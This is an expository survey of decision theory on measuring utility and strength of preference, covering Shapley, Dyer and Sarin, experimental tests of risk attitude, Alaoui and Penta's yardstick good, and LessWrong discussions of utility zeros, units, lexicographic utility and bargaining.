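The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a shorter list of conditions in 1975, which Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, restate. He assumed that the outcomes already lie in order along a range without gaps. Going from c to a must be at least as big an improvement as going from c to b exactly when a is at least as good as b, and the comparisons must not jump. The remaining condition allows us to swap the middle two outcomes:

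The step from b to a equals the step from d to c exactly when the step from c to a equals the step from d to b.

For example, suppose going from €170 to €250 is as big an improvement as going from €0 to €40. Then going from €40 to €250 must be as big an improvement as going from €0 to €170. This seems reasonable, since each longer step consists of the stretch from €40 to €170 plus one of the two equal improvements.

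For equal steps, Alt's condition follows from the swap. Let the step from a to b equal the step from d to e, and the step from b to c equal the step from e to f. Swapping in the first pair shows that the step from d to a equals the step from e to b, and swapping in the second shows that the step from e to b equals the step from f to c. The steps from d to a and from f to c are therefore equal, and another swap shows that the step from a to c equals the step from d to f. Shapley proved that his three conditions, like Alt's, yield an interval scale v whose differences rank the steps correctly.

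Qin and Shubik then argue that v must agree with VNM utility if the outcomes being compared are themselves VNM utilities. This is a mistake, because v = √u satisfies all of Shapley's conditions but its differences don't have the same ratios as those of u. Their proof uses the uniqueness theorem for VNM utility, which covers only functions whose averages rank lotteries. They suspect in any case that the two measures will differ in practice.

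Eva's answers might not fit any set of numbers. Suppose she says that A beats B by more than C beats D, but that B beats D by more than A beats C. The first answer requires v(A) − v(B) > v(C) − v(D). Adding v(B) − v(C) to both sides gives v(A) − v(C) > v(B) − v(D), which contradicts the second answer. Gerasimou considers such rankings perfectly reasonable and describes them as the rule rather than the exception. With only four flats, they are still a minority. If every long step has to outrank the shorter steps it contains, the six steps can be ranked without ties in sixteen ways, and six of those rankings fit no set of numbers.

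We might persuade Eva to change an answer by pointing out that the step from C to A and the step from D to B both include the step from C to B. But that argument assumes that steps in preference add up as lengths do, and Samuelson had seen "absolutely no a priori reason" why they should. Gerasimou therefore assigns a number to each pair of outcomes and doesn't require the numbers to add up. In his theory, Eva can say that one step is larger than another but not that it is twice as large, so the theory can't provide ratios of differences.

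### Response times, choice frequencies and payments

So far we have relied on what Eva tells us. Gerasimou lists other possible signs of a strong preference, such as how much she would pay, how quickly she chooses, how often she makes the same choice, how much effort she makes and how active certain parts of her brain are. He then considers data that combine choices with one further measurement for each pair of options, such as a rating, a response time or a payment, and works out when a single ranking of steps could produce all the data.

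When response times are used to measure strength of preference, a faster choice counts as a stronger preference. If Eva takes three seconds to choose flat A over flat B and four seconds to choose B over C, she should take at most three seconds to choose A over C. If she takes six, her response times can't reflect strength of preference in Gerasimou's sense. If she takes three or less, they might reflect it, but she might also choose quickly between two flats because they are easy to compare.

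Using choice frequencies has a further problem. In 1958, Gerard Debreu showed how to derive an interval scale from how often a person chooses one option over another. But practically everyone always chooses $5 over nothing, and likewise $5,000. Both frequencies are 1, so $5 and $5,000 would have the same utility. Gerasimou traces this objection to Davidson and Marschak and notes that theorists avoid it by assuming that no choice is ever certain. He also reports Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin's reply that someone whose choices vary at random doesn't behave like a person maximizing even an ordinal utility function, so it is odd that the theory gives her a cardinal one.

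Baccelli and Mongin made this point in a 2016 paper on Suppes's work. Ordinalists had usually claimed both that utility must have a basis in choice and that it can represent only an order. Baccelli and Mongin separated these claims and read Suppes as accepting the first and rejecting the second, since he took utility to represent differences in preference but tried to infer those differences from choices. For example, his experiment with Davidson and Siegel compared utility differences through bets on a die. However, as Ann and Bob showed, treating the differences found in bets as differences in strength of preference requires a further assumption about how people respond to chance.

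Payments look more promising because they involve choices but no chance. Suppose Eva finds flat B with an extra €200 a month as good as flat A, and flat D with an extra €150 as good as flat C. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, point out that this shows she prefers A to B more strongly than C to D only if the value of extra money doesn't depend on the flat. If D is in a city with plenty to spend money on and B is in a remote village, the €150 could matter more to her than the €200.

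### Comparing u with v

The decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring both u and v for the same person and treating the difference between them as the person's attitude to chance.

In Dyer and Sarin's example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss between eight oranges and none. The coin toss yields four oranges on average, so she is risk averse by the usual definition. But suppose that going from none to three is as big an improvement for her as going from three to eight. Then the decreasing value of additional oranges fully explains her indifference, and Dyer and Sarin call her "relatively risk neutral".

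Whether someone is relatively risk averse or relatively risk prone depends on two amounts, the one halfway between the prizes in strength of preference and the one that is as good as a coin toss between them. Ann's amounts for $0 and $100 were $50 and $25, so she is relatively risk averse, while Bob's were both $25. A person can be risk averse by the usual definition and relatively risk prone by the new one. The person with the oranges is risk averse in the usual sense because she accepts three oranges in place of a coin toss between none and eight, which pays four on average. If she says that two oranges are halfway between none and eight in strength of preference, she is also relatively risk prone, because she values the coin toss at more than the halfway amount.

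Dyer and Sarin also expressed the comparison as a formula. Economists commonly measure aversion to risk at a sum x by

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. To avoid a small fair gamble, a person will give up about r/2 times the variance of its payoffs. Dyer and Sarin define m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) in the same way for strength of preference. If u = φ(v), then

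r(x) − m(x) = v′(x)·k(x), where k(x) is −φ″/φ′ at v(x).

At $50, r is 0.01 for both Ann and Bob. Each would therefore give up about 50 cents to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $10, because the amount is roughly half of r times the variance, which is 100. Bob's m is also 0.01 and Ann's is 0, so his willingness to give up the 50 cents comes entirely from how much money matters to him, and hers entirely from her attitude to chance.

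Dyer and Sarin report an argument by David Bell and Raiffa that a rational person's k should be the same at every level of x. If so, u must be either a positive affine transformation of v or an exponential function of it. Ann's square root does not meet this requirement.

The method depends on finding v independently. Dyer and Sarin reject inferring it from gambles, since that would make everyone relatively risk neutral by definition. Payments work only under the condition described above, so the remaining option is to rely on people's judgments about their own preferences. Dyer and Sarin (1979) had already proposed asking people to rank pairs of alternatives by how strongly they prefer one alternative to the other, but no one can verify the answers by observing choices.

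Decision analysts often rely on judgments of strength of preference without noticing. When they compare sites for an airport, for instance, they may score each site separately on cost, noise and travel time and then add the scores. In a dialogue in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Dyer tells a sceptical Smith that anyone who assigns such scores without asking about explicit trade-offs is implicitly assuming strength of preference.

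### Measuring both in the same people

*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* applied this comparison to farmers who faced uncertain prices. The researchers measured u and v for 253 farmers in two consecutive years and concluded that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct.

But such a comparison can mislead if the researchers calculate u by assuming expected utility. They would overlook Dan's probability weighting and wrongly conclude that his u and v differ. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, therefore tested whether u and v agree after allowing for probability weighting.

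They recruited 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan and excluded three who seemed not to understand the instructions. The experiment used sums in French francs, each worth about 17 US cents, and the choices were hypothetical. To find u, Abdellaoui and colleagues used a method that Wakker and Daniel Deneffe had published in 1996. A student first compared two gambles:

- 5,000 francs with probability 1/3, and otherwise 2,000
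- t₁ francs with probability 1/3, and otherwise 1,000

The experimenter varied t₁ until the gambles were equally good. If the student gives the chance of 1/3 a weight w, this means that

w[u(t₁) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w)[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The experimenter then put t₁ in place of 5,000 in the first gamble and looked for a sum t₂ to replace t₁ in the second. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so

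u(t₂) − u(t₁) = u(t₁) − u(5,000).

The weight w cancels, so the two steps in utility are equal however the student treats probabilities. Repeating the procedure up to t₆ gives six equal steps.

To find v, they asked, without mentioning gambles, which sum would be as big an improvement on t₁ as t₁ was on 5,000. With further questions they again obtained six steps. The average answers were as follows.

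| Utility | Sum found from gambles (francs) | Sum found from strength of preference (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows match by design. In the other five, the sum from strength of preference is higher, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students gave too much weight to the two sums the questions started from, which would lengthen every later step without changing the shape of the curve much.

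The students might have used the same shortcut for both kinds of question. In the gambles, the step from one sum to the next has to make up for a loss of 1,000 francs in the other branch, so people may judge the size of the step directly. To check this, 34 of the students also named the sure sum they found as good as a gamble between t₆ and 5,000 francs. When the chance of t₆ was 1/3, their average answer was 10,011 francs, fairly close to the 11,002 francs that had a utility of 1/3 in the earlier gambles.

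For a chance of 2/3, they named 13,329 francs on average. Under expected utility, this sum should have a utility of 2/3, but in the earlier gambles the sum with that utility was 18,023 francs, about 4,700 francs ($800) more. Earlier studies had found that people typically give a chance of 1/3 a weight of about 1/3 and a chance of 2/3 a weight of only about 0.51. If we use 0.51 as the utility of the sure sum, the prediction from the earlier gambles falls to about 14,500 francs, and the difference of about 1,200 is no longer statistically significant. After the same correction, the answers agreed with the strength-of-preference scale.

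On average, the students resembled Dan. They weighted probabilities, and once Abdellaoui and colleagues corrected for that, the same curve described their gambles and their judgments about improvements. Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder had reported a similar result in 1999 for time spent with migraine.

This is the best evidence for treating a corrected u as a measure of v, but it is limited. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two scales. Abdellaoui and colleagues took the weights from other people's studies, and they found nothing significant when they analysed students individually. The group average could also look neutral if half the students were relatively risk averse and the other half relatively risk prone. Such differences are possible because the individual estimates of how curved v is varied nearly three times as much as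 those for u, although some of that variation must be error.

### Weighting probabilities or valuing chances

Abdellaoui and colleagues used probability weights to describe what people do. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may also use them. She would value a gamble with a probability p of the better outcome as

u(worse) + R(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)],

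where R(p) is the importance the person gives to a chance p of doing better than the worse outcome. Dan's rule is the case R(p) = p². Buchak interprets u as how much the person values each outcome and R as her attitude to the way good and bad outcomes are spread over the possibilities. For Dan's $50, the ratio of differences in value is then R(0.71), or about 0.5.

Buchak has to deny that rationality requires the independence axiom, since Dan violates it. Her theory also doesn't identify Ann's caution, because Ann's choices satisfy independence and so we would infer R(p) = p from them.

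In *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015), Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson give chances themselves a value. They argue that a person can want a half chance of $100 more than half as much as she wants $100, or less than half as much, just as she can want two oranges less than twice as much as one. For Ann, a half chance of $100 is as good as $25, which has a strength of 0.25, so the half chance is worth a quarter as much to her as the $100 itself. Expected utility theory is then the special case in which the value of a chance is proportional to its size. Bradley and Stefánsson's view can also accommodate Diamond's coin toss, because someone may value Mia and Leo each having had a chance of the prize.

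This account describes Ann more naturally than the regret story did, but it predicts very little by itself. If a person may attach any value to any chance, we cannot infer how Ann values a chance of 0.7 from how she values a half chance. Further conditions could connect the two values, but they would need their own defence.

### A second good as a yardstick

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, separate strength of preference from attitude to chance while keeping all the VNM axioms. To say how much a sum of money is worth to Eva, we have to compare it with something else, so they start by imagining a second good, y. If she would exchange $50 for half a unit of y and $100 for a whole unit, with no chance involved in either exchange, then the value of money, f, is 0.5 at $50 and 1 at $100.

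The yardstick has to meet two conditions. First, when nothing is uncertain, Eva must rank combinations of money m and an amount y of the second good by the sum f(m) + y. A change from one amount of money to another is then worth the same amount of the second good to her, however much of it she already has. Second, her choices between gambles on money must not depend on how much of the second good she has. Alaoui and Penta call this second condition yardstick neutrality.

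If she also satisfies the VNM axioms for gambles on both goods, her utility function must have the form

u(m, y) = g(f(m) + y), where g(x) = x or g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α,

apart from the choice of zero and unit. The number α can be positive or negative and represents her attitude to "pure risk". With no y, this reduces to u = g(f).

The proof is short. Eva ranks sure combinations by f(m) + y, so u must be an increasing function g of that sum. By neutrality, giving her extra y doesn't change how she ranks gambles on money. By the uniqueness theorem, g(x + y) must therefore be a positive affine transformation of g(x) for every fixed y. The exponential function meets this requirement, since

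1 − e^(−α(x+y)) = e^(−αy)·(1 − e^(−αx)) + (1 − e^(−αy)).

The right-hand side multiplies the old value by a positive number and adds a constant. A standard result shows that only linear and exponential functions behave this way.

Suppose α = 1, so that g(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and ask which chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, is as good as $50 for certain. Eva's answer is

p = (1 − e^(−0.5))/(1 − e^(−1)) = 0.393/0.632 = 0.62.

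The strength of the middle outcome is 0.5, but its indifference probability is 0.62. For an outcome halfway between the two reference outcomes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−α/2)), so p is 0.5 when α is 0 and 0.38 when α is −1. The size of α depends on the unit of y. If we measure y in units half as large, the values of f become 0, 1 and 2, α drops to ½, and Eva still answers 0.62.

Ann's square root doesn't fit this framework. If her strengths of preference are amounts of a yardstick good, giving her one unit of it changes her indifference probability for $50 from 0.71 to (√1.5 − 1)/(√2 − 1), or 0.54, which violates neutrality. An exponential g with α = 1.76 also gives 0.71 for $50, but it gives 0.43 for $25, whereas Ann says 0.5. So once we know f, we can use one answer to find α and a second to test the theory.

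Bell and Raiffa had reached the same two forms by requiring a constant k, and Alaoui and Penta divide risk aversion into two parts using the same formula as Dyer and Sarin. Alaoui and Penta add a way to define f through exchanges instead of introspection, and a reason for k to be constant.

Alaoui and Penta apply the result to firms. They argue that a firm that maximizes profit need not be neutral towards risk, as economists usually assume, because counting each dollar of profit the same concerns only sure profits. With dollars as the yardstick, f is linear, but α may still be positive, so the firm may buy insurance. They also point out that many economists are inconsistent in denying that u has any connection with preferences between sure things while inferring a firm's attitude to risk from such preferences.

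Another application concerns gambles on dates. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to Eva today, 0.9 in a year and 0.81 in two years. A coin toss between getting it today and getting it in two years is worth 0.905 on average, more than the 0.9 from a certain prize in one year. If g is linear, she must prefer the toss. Alaoui and Penta cite experiments in which people tend to avoid such gambles, and a high enough α allows for this. With α = 2, she prefers the certain date. Her discounting of sure prizes stays the same, so in this case f alone can't explain her choice.

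Alaoui and Penta also assume that a person has the same α for every kind of outcome. In their example, a rich Formula 1 driver insures his property even though each extra dollar matters to him almost as much as the last, which suggests a positive α. If he still takes great risks on the track, each further racing success must matter more to him than the last. Psychologists have found that people's choices between monetary gambles often predict their risk-taking elsewhere poorly. Alaoui and Penta reply that they would expect this if f has a different shape for money and for racing. The reply is plausible, but testing it would require measuring both shapes without using gambles.

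### How much depends on the yardstick

Without y, we can't separate f from g. Eva's choices between gambles on money give utilities of 0, 0.62 and 1, which fit both f = 0, 0.5, 1 with α = 1 and f = 0, 0.62, 1 with α = 0. Alaoui and Penta use the second kind of description to prove that every increasing VNM utility function for money fits their framework. Gambles on money therefore don't resolve the problem that Ellsberg's distinction raised.

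The one partial exception is a utility function that lacks an upper or lower limit. If α is positive, g has an upper limit, and so does u, so a utility function with no upper limit rules out a positive α. Similarly, one with no lower limit rules out a negative α. Bernoulli's logarithm has neither limit, so it requires α to be 0. But this inference depends on how someone would value unlimited fortunes and fortunes close to zero, which no experiment can establish.

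Separating f from g depends on the yardstick, which lets us find f from sure exchanges even if we drop neutrality. Neutrality restricts g, which could otherwise be any increasing function, including Ann's square root.

It is less clear that f measures strength of preference. Ranking combinations by f(m) + y gives the same order as ranking them by the product of e^(f(m)) and e^y. In the sum, the steps from $0 to $50 and from $50 to $100 are equal. In the product, $0, $50 and $100 have the values 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the steps are 0.65 and 1.07. We cannot tell from sure exchanges that the sum is right and the product wrong. We get an interval scale because we chose to add, as in Fishburn's example of goods with separate scores.

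We can read f as strength of preference only if we assume that every unit of y matters equally to Eva. Otherwise f is only the rate at which she exchanges money for y. Alaoui and Penta would probably accept that description, since they regard the value of money as relative to something else. But two people who exchange money for y at the same rates have the same f, so f can't explain why they might choose differently between gambles on money.

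Finding a suitable good is harder. Alaoui and Penta suggest approximating the ideal yardstick with a good such as the number of anonymous strangers who each receive a fixed token. We could test whether Eva exchanges money for tokens at the same rate however many strangers already have one, and whether that number affects her choices between gambles on money. If she cares more about the first thousand strangers than about the tenth thousand, this good will probably fail the first test.

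Alaoui and Penta prove that if any suitable stand-in exists, every candidate that passes both tests is suitable. But we can't establish that one exists from choices involving only money and tokens, because those choices don't reveal how tokens exchange for the ideal yardstick. If we assume that a suitable stand-in exists, her choices determine the shape of f and whether α is positive, zero or negative. To compare the size of α between two people, we must also assume that a token is worth the same amount of the yardstick to both.

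## Agent foundations: utility with an explicit zero and unit, 2010 onward

Alaoui and Penta introduced a second good because they wanted to learn more about a person than her choices between gambles reveal. Writers on agent foundations, a field that studies how an idealized decision maker would reason, have mostly accepted the VNM function as only a summary of those choices. They look for ways to state it that discourage people from reading more into the numbers. Much of this writing has appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

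### A baseline and a unit

nyan_sandwich (2013), in *Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post published under that pseudonym, asks what it could mean that being turned into a whale for a day is worth "10.3 Awesomes". By itself, the number means nothing. nyan_sandwich allows only two operations on utilities, comparing them and averaging them by probability. Anyone who does something else with a utility, such as checking whether it is positive, commits a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data.

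To get a usable number, we choose a baseline and a unit, subtract the baseline's utility from that of the whale day, and divide by the unit, which is also a difference in utility. If the baseline is a normal day and the unit is the utility gained by adding a tasty sandwich to it, the whale day might be "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day". This is still a ratio of differences, but the phrase includes both reference outcomes, so everyone with the same preferences will agree with it whatever scale they use.

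If we make the whale day the baseline instead, a normal day is 500 sandwiches below it. We have only moved the zero, so this doesn't make ordinary life miserable. The unit is the first sandwich, and "500 sandwiches" means only that the person finds a sure sandwich exactly as good as a 1/500 chance of the whale day, with a normal day otherwise. It doesn't mean that the whale day is as good as a day with 500 sandwiches, which would be unpleasant. A commenter objected that a risk-averse person would need an extra term for her dislike of risk, but Luce and Raiffa had warned against allowing for risk twice in this way.

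We can combine such a statement with another to compare new gambles. Suppose a normal day is rainy, and the person also finds a sandwich as good as a 30% chance of sun. If a normal day has utility 0 and a sandwich day has utility 1, the rule for outcomes above the better reference outcome gives a whale day a utility of 1/(1/500) = 500 and a sunny day a utility of 1/0.3 = 10/3. Certain sun is therefore as good as a (10/3)/500 = 1/150 chance of a whale day. Any other answer would conflict with her two comparisons, even though she never compared sun with whales directly.

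These numbers don't determine how much she would like a sunny day with a sandwich, because that day is a separate outcome with its own utility. For example, nyan_sandwich imagines someone who grew up believing that bread in the sun is bad. The utility of having both is 10/3 + 1 only if she is indifferent between two coin tosses, one between a sunny day with a sandwich and a normal day, the other between a sunny day and a day with a sandwich. The two tosses then have equal expected utility, so u(both) + 0 = 10/3 + 1. She may be indifferent only when she is hungry.

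Another commenter pointed out that a day as a whale is not a complete outcome. If a wizard can turn people into whales, magic exists, and most of the expected utility would come from what magic does afterwards. nyan_sandwich answered that the phrase stands for a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. The theory permits this because a lottery can serve as a reference point. But the baseline and the unit then depend on what the person believes. If she learns that the sandwich shop is dirty, the unit shrinks, and the whale day becomes worth more sandwiches even though her view of whales has not changed. nyan_sandwich concedes that this way of speaking stops working once probabilities change.

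The sign of the unit also matters. If the unit were the step from a normal day down to a day with a toothache, dividing by it would reverse her preferences, as happened when we gave Anna's scale to her opposite, Otto. A commenter noticed that the first version of the post allowed this, and nyan_sandwich added an instruction to divide by the absolute value of the unit.

*Terminology suggestion*, another forum post from 2013, proposes saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils". People who speak of utils remember that the unit is arbitrary, as with metres, but tend to forget that the zero is arbitrary too, so they add and double utilities. Suppose we ask two people with identical preferences to double the utility of a whale day. Doubling makes them disagree, because the one whose baseline is a normal day goes from 500 to 1,000, while the one whose baseline is the whale day itself stays at 0.

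nyan_sandwich also dismisses arguments about utility that don't mention uncertainty. Suppose a woman with 40 years left refuses a gamble that gives her 80 years with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills her at once. If every year had the same utility, the gamble would be worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 years, so her VNM utility isn't proportional to years, however good her reasons for thinking that each year matters equally. That is correct as a description of her choices. But if she agrees with Harsanyi that u ought to follow how much things matter, the same reasons might persuade her to accept the gamble. So an argument that doesn't mention gambles can still bear on which utility function to have.

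### Lunch, horrors and the size of the stakes

nyan_sandwich argues that using sandwiches as the unit for terrible choices is like using a kitchen thermometer to measure microkelvin temperatures in a physics experiment. The post's example is set in hell, where the options are a date with Satan, a month of roasting as a whale in a lake of fire, and the conversion of the whole universe into paper clips. nyan_sandwich assigns a utility of 1 to the date, which is the best option, 0 to the paper clips, and about 0.999 to the lake of fire, and concludes that the choice is "isomorphic in every way" to choosing lunch from a bacon sandwich, a turkey sandwich and a handful of dirt.

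The claim is true of lunch only if the turkey sandwich also gets 0.999. If it does, every lottery over the horrors has a matching lottery over the lunches, and the person ranks both sets the same way. It doesn't matter that all the horrors are bad, because she has to choose one of them and shifting the zero affects them all equally.

Rating the fire at 0.999 means that the person would accept a 0.1% risk of losing the universe to have the date instead. One reader thought it odd to rate the fire only 0.1% below a date described as clearly best, but the rating doesn't mean that the two are nearly as good as each other. nyan_sandwich equates the paper clips with a couple of hundred billion deaths. If every death counts equally, a 0.1% risk of them is as bad as about 200 million deaths, which seems far too much to accept to avoid one month of torture. The rating should probably be much closer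 to 1, and nyan_sandwich suspects that it reflects a failure to grasp the numbers involved.

The scaling also discards how much depends on each choice. Suppose Vera faces both choices but has time to think about only one, and will settle the other by tossing a coin between its best and worst options. On each choice's own scale, the coin toss has an expected utility 0.5 below that of the best option, so she seems to have no reason to think about the universe rather than lunch.

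One more answer from Vera is enough to compare the stakes. We ask what risk of getting the paper clips instead of the date she would accept to eat the bacon sandwich rather than dirt. Suppose she says one in a billion, and what she eats doesn't affect how much the rest matters to her. With the paper clips at 0 and the date at 1, the step from dirt to the bacon sandwich is 0.000000001. Leaving lunch to a coin toss lowers her expected utility by half of that, while leaving the universe to a coin toss still lowers it by 0.5. We needed two answers to connect Anna's raffle prizes with her food, but one is enough here because Vera gets a result from both choices and the zero of the lunch scale cancels.

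nyan_sandwich partly anticipates this. The post attributes the feeling that the choice in hell is more important to the fact that decisions usually compete for thought, money and energy, and grants that such competition links them. So the claim holds for a choice that has no effect on any other. Few real choices are like that, and someone who scales each of them from 0 to 1 needs a common pair of reference outcomes to decide which deserves her attention.

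nyan_sandwich called the scaled numbers "dimensionless" and hoped that they would prove as useful as the Reynolds number in engineering. This is a ratio calculated from a flow's speed, size, density and viscosity, and it helps predict when vortices will form in any fluid. A commenter replied that nothing had cancelled out. On this view, the numbers still had a unit, a difference between two of the options, which nyan_sandwich had merely left unwritten, and expecting insight from them was "numerology". Another commenter pointed out that a ratio of two utility differences really is dimensionless, provided that we treat it as a function of three outcomes.

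The second commenter is right about the units, since 0.999 is one difference divided by another. But the first has a point about the Reynolds number. Engineers found by experiment and theory that flows with the same Reynolds number behave alike. Two choices with the same scaled utilities are alike because of how we defined the utilities, so we learn nothing new about either choice from the match.

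### Caring more about everything

Suppose we multiply all of a person's utilities by 1,000. This is a positive affine transformation, so she makes every choice as before.

Multiplying her utilities by 1,000 doesn't make her try harder, because effort is part of the outcome and its disutility is multiplied too. Suppose the sandwich adds 1 and walking through the rain to get it subtracts 0.4. She goes, because 1 − 0.4 is positive. After the multiplication, the sandwich adds 1,000 and the walk subtracts 400, so she still goes. If the walk had originally subtracted 1.2, she would have stayed at home both before and after the multiplication.

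To make her try harder, we would have to multiply the value of the sandwich alone. If it is worth 2 instead of 1, she will take a walk with a disutility of 1.2. "She cares more about sandwiches" can therefore describe a difference in VNM utility if it means more relative to other things, but "she cares more about everything" can't. A passionate person and a placid one have the same utility function if they rank all lotteries alike. Someone too listless to get up for breakfast has a different utility function, since she gives effort more weight relative to food.

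### Utility as influence

Multiplying a whole utility function by a positive constant does matter when several people's utilities are added together. *VNM expected utility theory*, a 2010 LessWrong post, describes a group whose members each assign utilities to several charities and then choose the charity with the highest total. A member who multiplies her utilities by 1,000 would make the same choices on her own, but she can outvote everyone else in the group. The group could prevent this by requiring every member's utilities to have the same mean and variance.

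This rule gives the members equal influence, not equal well-being. A member may care deeply about which charity gets the money and be no better off whichever wins. The writer therefore recommends a separate term, welfare, for how well someone's life goes. A woman who gives her lunch to a stranger may sacrifice some welfare but not VNM utility, because she preferred to give the lunch away and the option she prefers has the higher expected utility by definition. The two ideas are still easy to confuse. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people often talk past each other because some use "utility function" for what someone ultimately cares about and others use it for narrower comparisons.

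The 2010 post treats continuity as the theory's main weakness. Suppose Sam would love to be immortal and also prefers green socks to red ones. Continuity requires that he take green socks for certain over red socks with some very small chance of immortality. The writer doesn't think Sam must do this to be rational.

The proposed solution is to interpret a VNM preference as one that is strong in a given context, meaning it is some finite fraction of the strongest preferences there. If the possible outcomes include immortality, Sam counts as indifferent between the colours, meaning he won't give up any chance of something important to get green. If only socks and ice cream are at stake, his preference for green is strong enough to count, and we can give it a number.

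The writer uses the same idea to defend the independence axiom against a case like Diamond's, in which a parent finds it equally good to give a car to her son or to her daughter, but prefers to toss a coin. On the contextual reading, independence implies only that she wouldn't give up anything important to toss the coin. If the context contains only the car, she may still prefer the toss, but not if tossing added a 2% risk that neither child gets the car.

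This protects independence by not applying it to the parent's weaker preferences. Her liking for the toss is a real preference that affects what she does and violates the axiom. Anyone who thinks rationality requires independence would presumably want it to cover weak preferences as well.

### Concerns with no finite ratio

Melvin Hausner worked out in the early 1950s what remains if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate his theorem. An agent who satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but each outcome's utility may be an ordered list of numbers. As Blume and colleagues explain in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, we average each entry separately and then compare the lists as a dictionary orders words. For lists of two,

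(a₁, a₂) is better than (b₁, b₂) if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

For Sam, the first entry stands for immortality and the second for socks. An ordinary life with red socks is (0, 0), an ordinary life with green socks is (0, 1), and immortality with red socks is (1, 0). A 50% chance of immortality, with red socks either way, has the expected list (0.5, 0). A 49.9999% chance of immortality, with green socks either way, has (0.499999, 1). Sam chooses the 50% chance, but if both options offered 50%, he would take the one with green socks.

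Suppose we try to measure the utility of the green socks with an ordinary life in red socks as the worse reference outcome and immortality as the better one. A gamble that gives immortality with probability p has the list (p, 0), and the green socks have the list (0, 1). The gamble is worse than the green socks at p = 0 and better at every p above 0. No value of p makes Sam indifferent, so the ratio that would give the socks their utility doesn't exist. Any positive utility would be too high, and a utility of 0 would rank the green socks equal to the red ones.

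Shakerinava and colleagues describe the reverse case, an outcome so bad that no risk of it is acceptable. If P and Q are both safe and P is better, adding any chance of the terrible outcome to P makes it worse than Q. The person who wouldn't risk food poisoning for cake and the one who wouldn't risk death to cure hay fever could have preferences of this kind. Shakerinava and colleagues have artificial agents in mind, and in their example an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route but goes for the reward when both routes are equally safe.

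The zero and unit of such a utility are less simple. Hausner's theorem allows us to change a list of two to

(a, b) → (k·a + c, m·b + h·a + d), with k and m positive.

The first entry is measured on an ordinary interval scale. So is the second, except that we may also add any multiple h of the first entry to it. This can't affect Sam's choices, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, and then the added amounts are equal too. But it means that we can't say whether an immortal life has a higher or lower second entry than an ordinary one. There are now five constants to fix, so two reference outcomes no longer settle the scale, but the three we gave to Sam do.

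The theorem doesn't determine how many entries an agent needs. In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1971) derived the levels from the agent's preferences by sorting the intervals between outcomes into classes. Another option is to give each outcome a single number from a system that includes infinitely small quantities. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* mentions both this approach and ordered lists.

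The 2010 post applies Hausner's theory to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he would never prefer an 80.0001% chance of living some finite number of years to an 80% chance of living forever with a further 0.0001% chance of an enormously long life. The writer suggests that Yudkowsky ranks immortality on a higher level. But an ordinary VNM utility can also produce this preference. If every finite life has a utility below 1 and living forever has a utility of 2, the chance of living forever is worth at least 1.6 and the alternative is worth less than 0.81. We need a second level only if the utility of finite lives grows without limit as they get longer, because then whatever finite utility we gave to living forever, some finite life would have a higher one. Yudkowsky's remark that he loves life "without limit or upper bound" suggests that his utility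 does grow this way.

A second level would rarely affect what anyone does. Sam can choose by colour only if his options are exactly tied for immortality. If he just can't tell which is better, he ought to keep thinking. The writer's most plausible exception is two online sock auctions that end at the same moment, so Sam runs out of time to think. The writer concludes that ordinary VNM utility nearly always gives the right answer even for agents like Sam. Probably few people are like Sam, since someone who crosses a busy road to buy green socks accepts a small risk of death, and so a slightly smaller chance of whatever he hopes to live for.

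### Setting the units by bargaining

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) again raises the problem of the member who multiplies her numbers by 1,000. If Cookie Monster gets a "bazillion" units of utility from every cookie, someone who maximizes total utility should give him nearly everything. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, has no direct answer to how large each person's unit should be. He thinks we understand better how much weight each person should have and what default outcome should count as zero for everyone, so he derives the units from those.

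For two people with equal weight, the method is to calculate how much each gains over the default and choose the lottery with the highest product of gains. John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining in 1950. Suppose Mia and Leo will end up with holiday Z if they can't agree. Z has utility 0 for both, X gives Mia 1 and Leo 0.3, and Y gives Mia 0.4 and Leo 1. If they choose X with probability p and Y otherwise, the product is

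(0.4 + 0.6p)(1 − 0.7p),

which is highest at p = 8/21, or about 0.38. Mia's expected utility is then about 0.63 and Leo's about 0.73. Halving all of Leo's numbers would halve the product for every p and leave the best p unchanged, so we don't need to know his unit in advance.

We can then choose the units so that each person's expected utility under this lottery is 1. This multiplies Mia's utilities by about 1.59 and Leo's by about 1.36. X is now worth 1.59 to Mia and 0.41 to Leo, and Y is worth 0.64 to Mia and 1.36 to Leo, so both total 2. One of Mia's old units counts for 7/6 of one of Leo's, the rate at which we found X and Y equally good.

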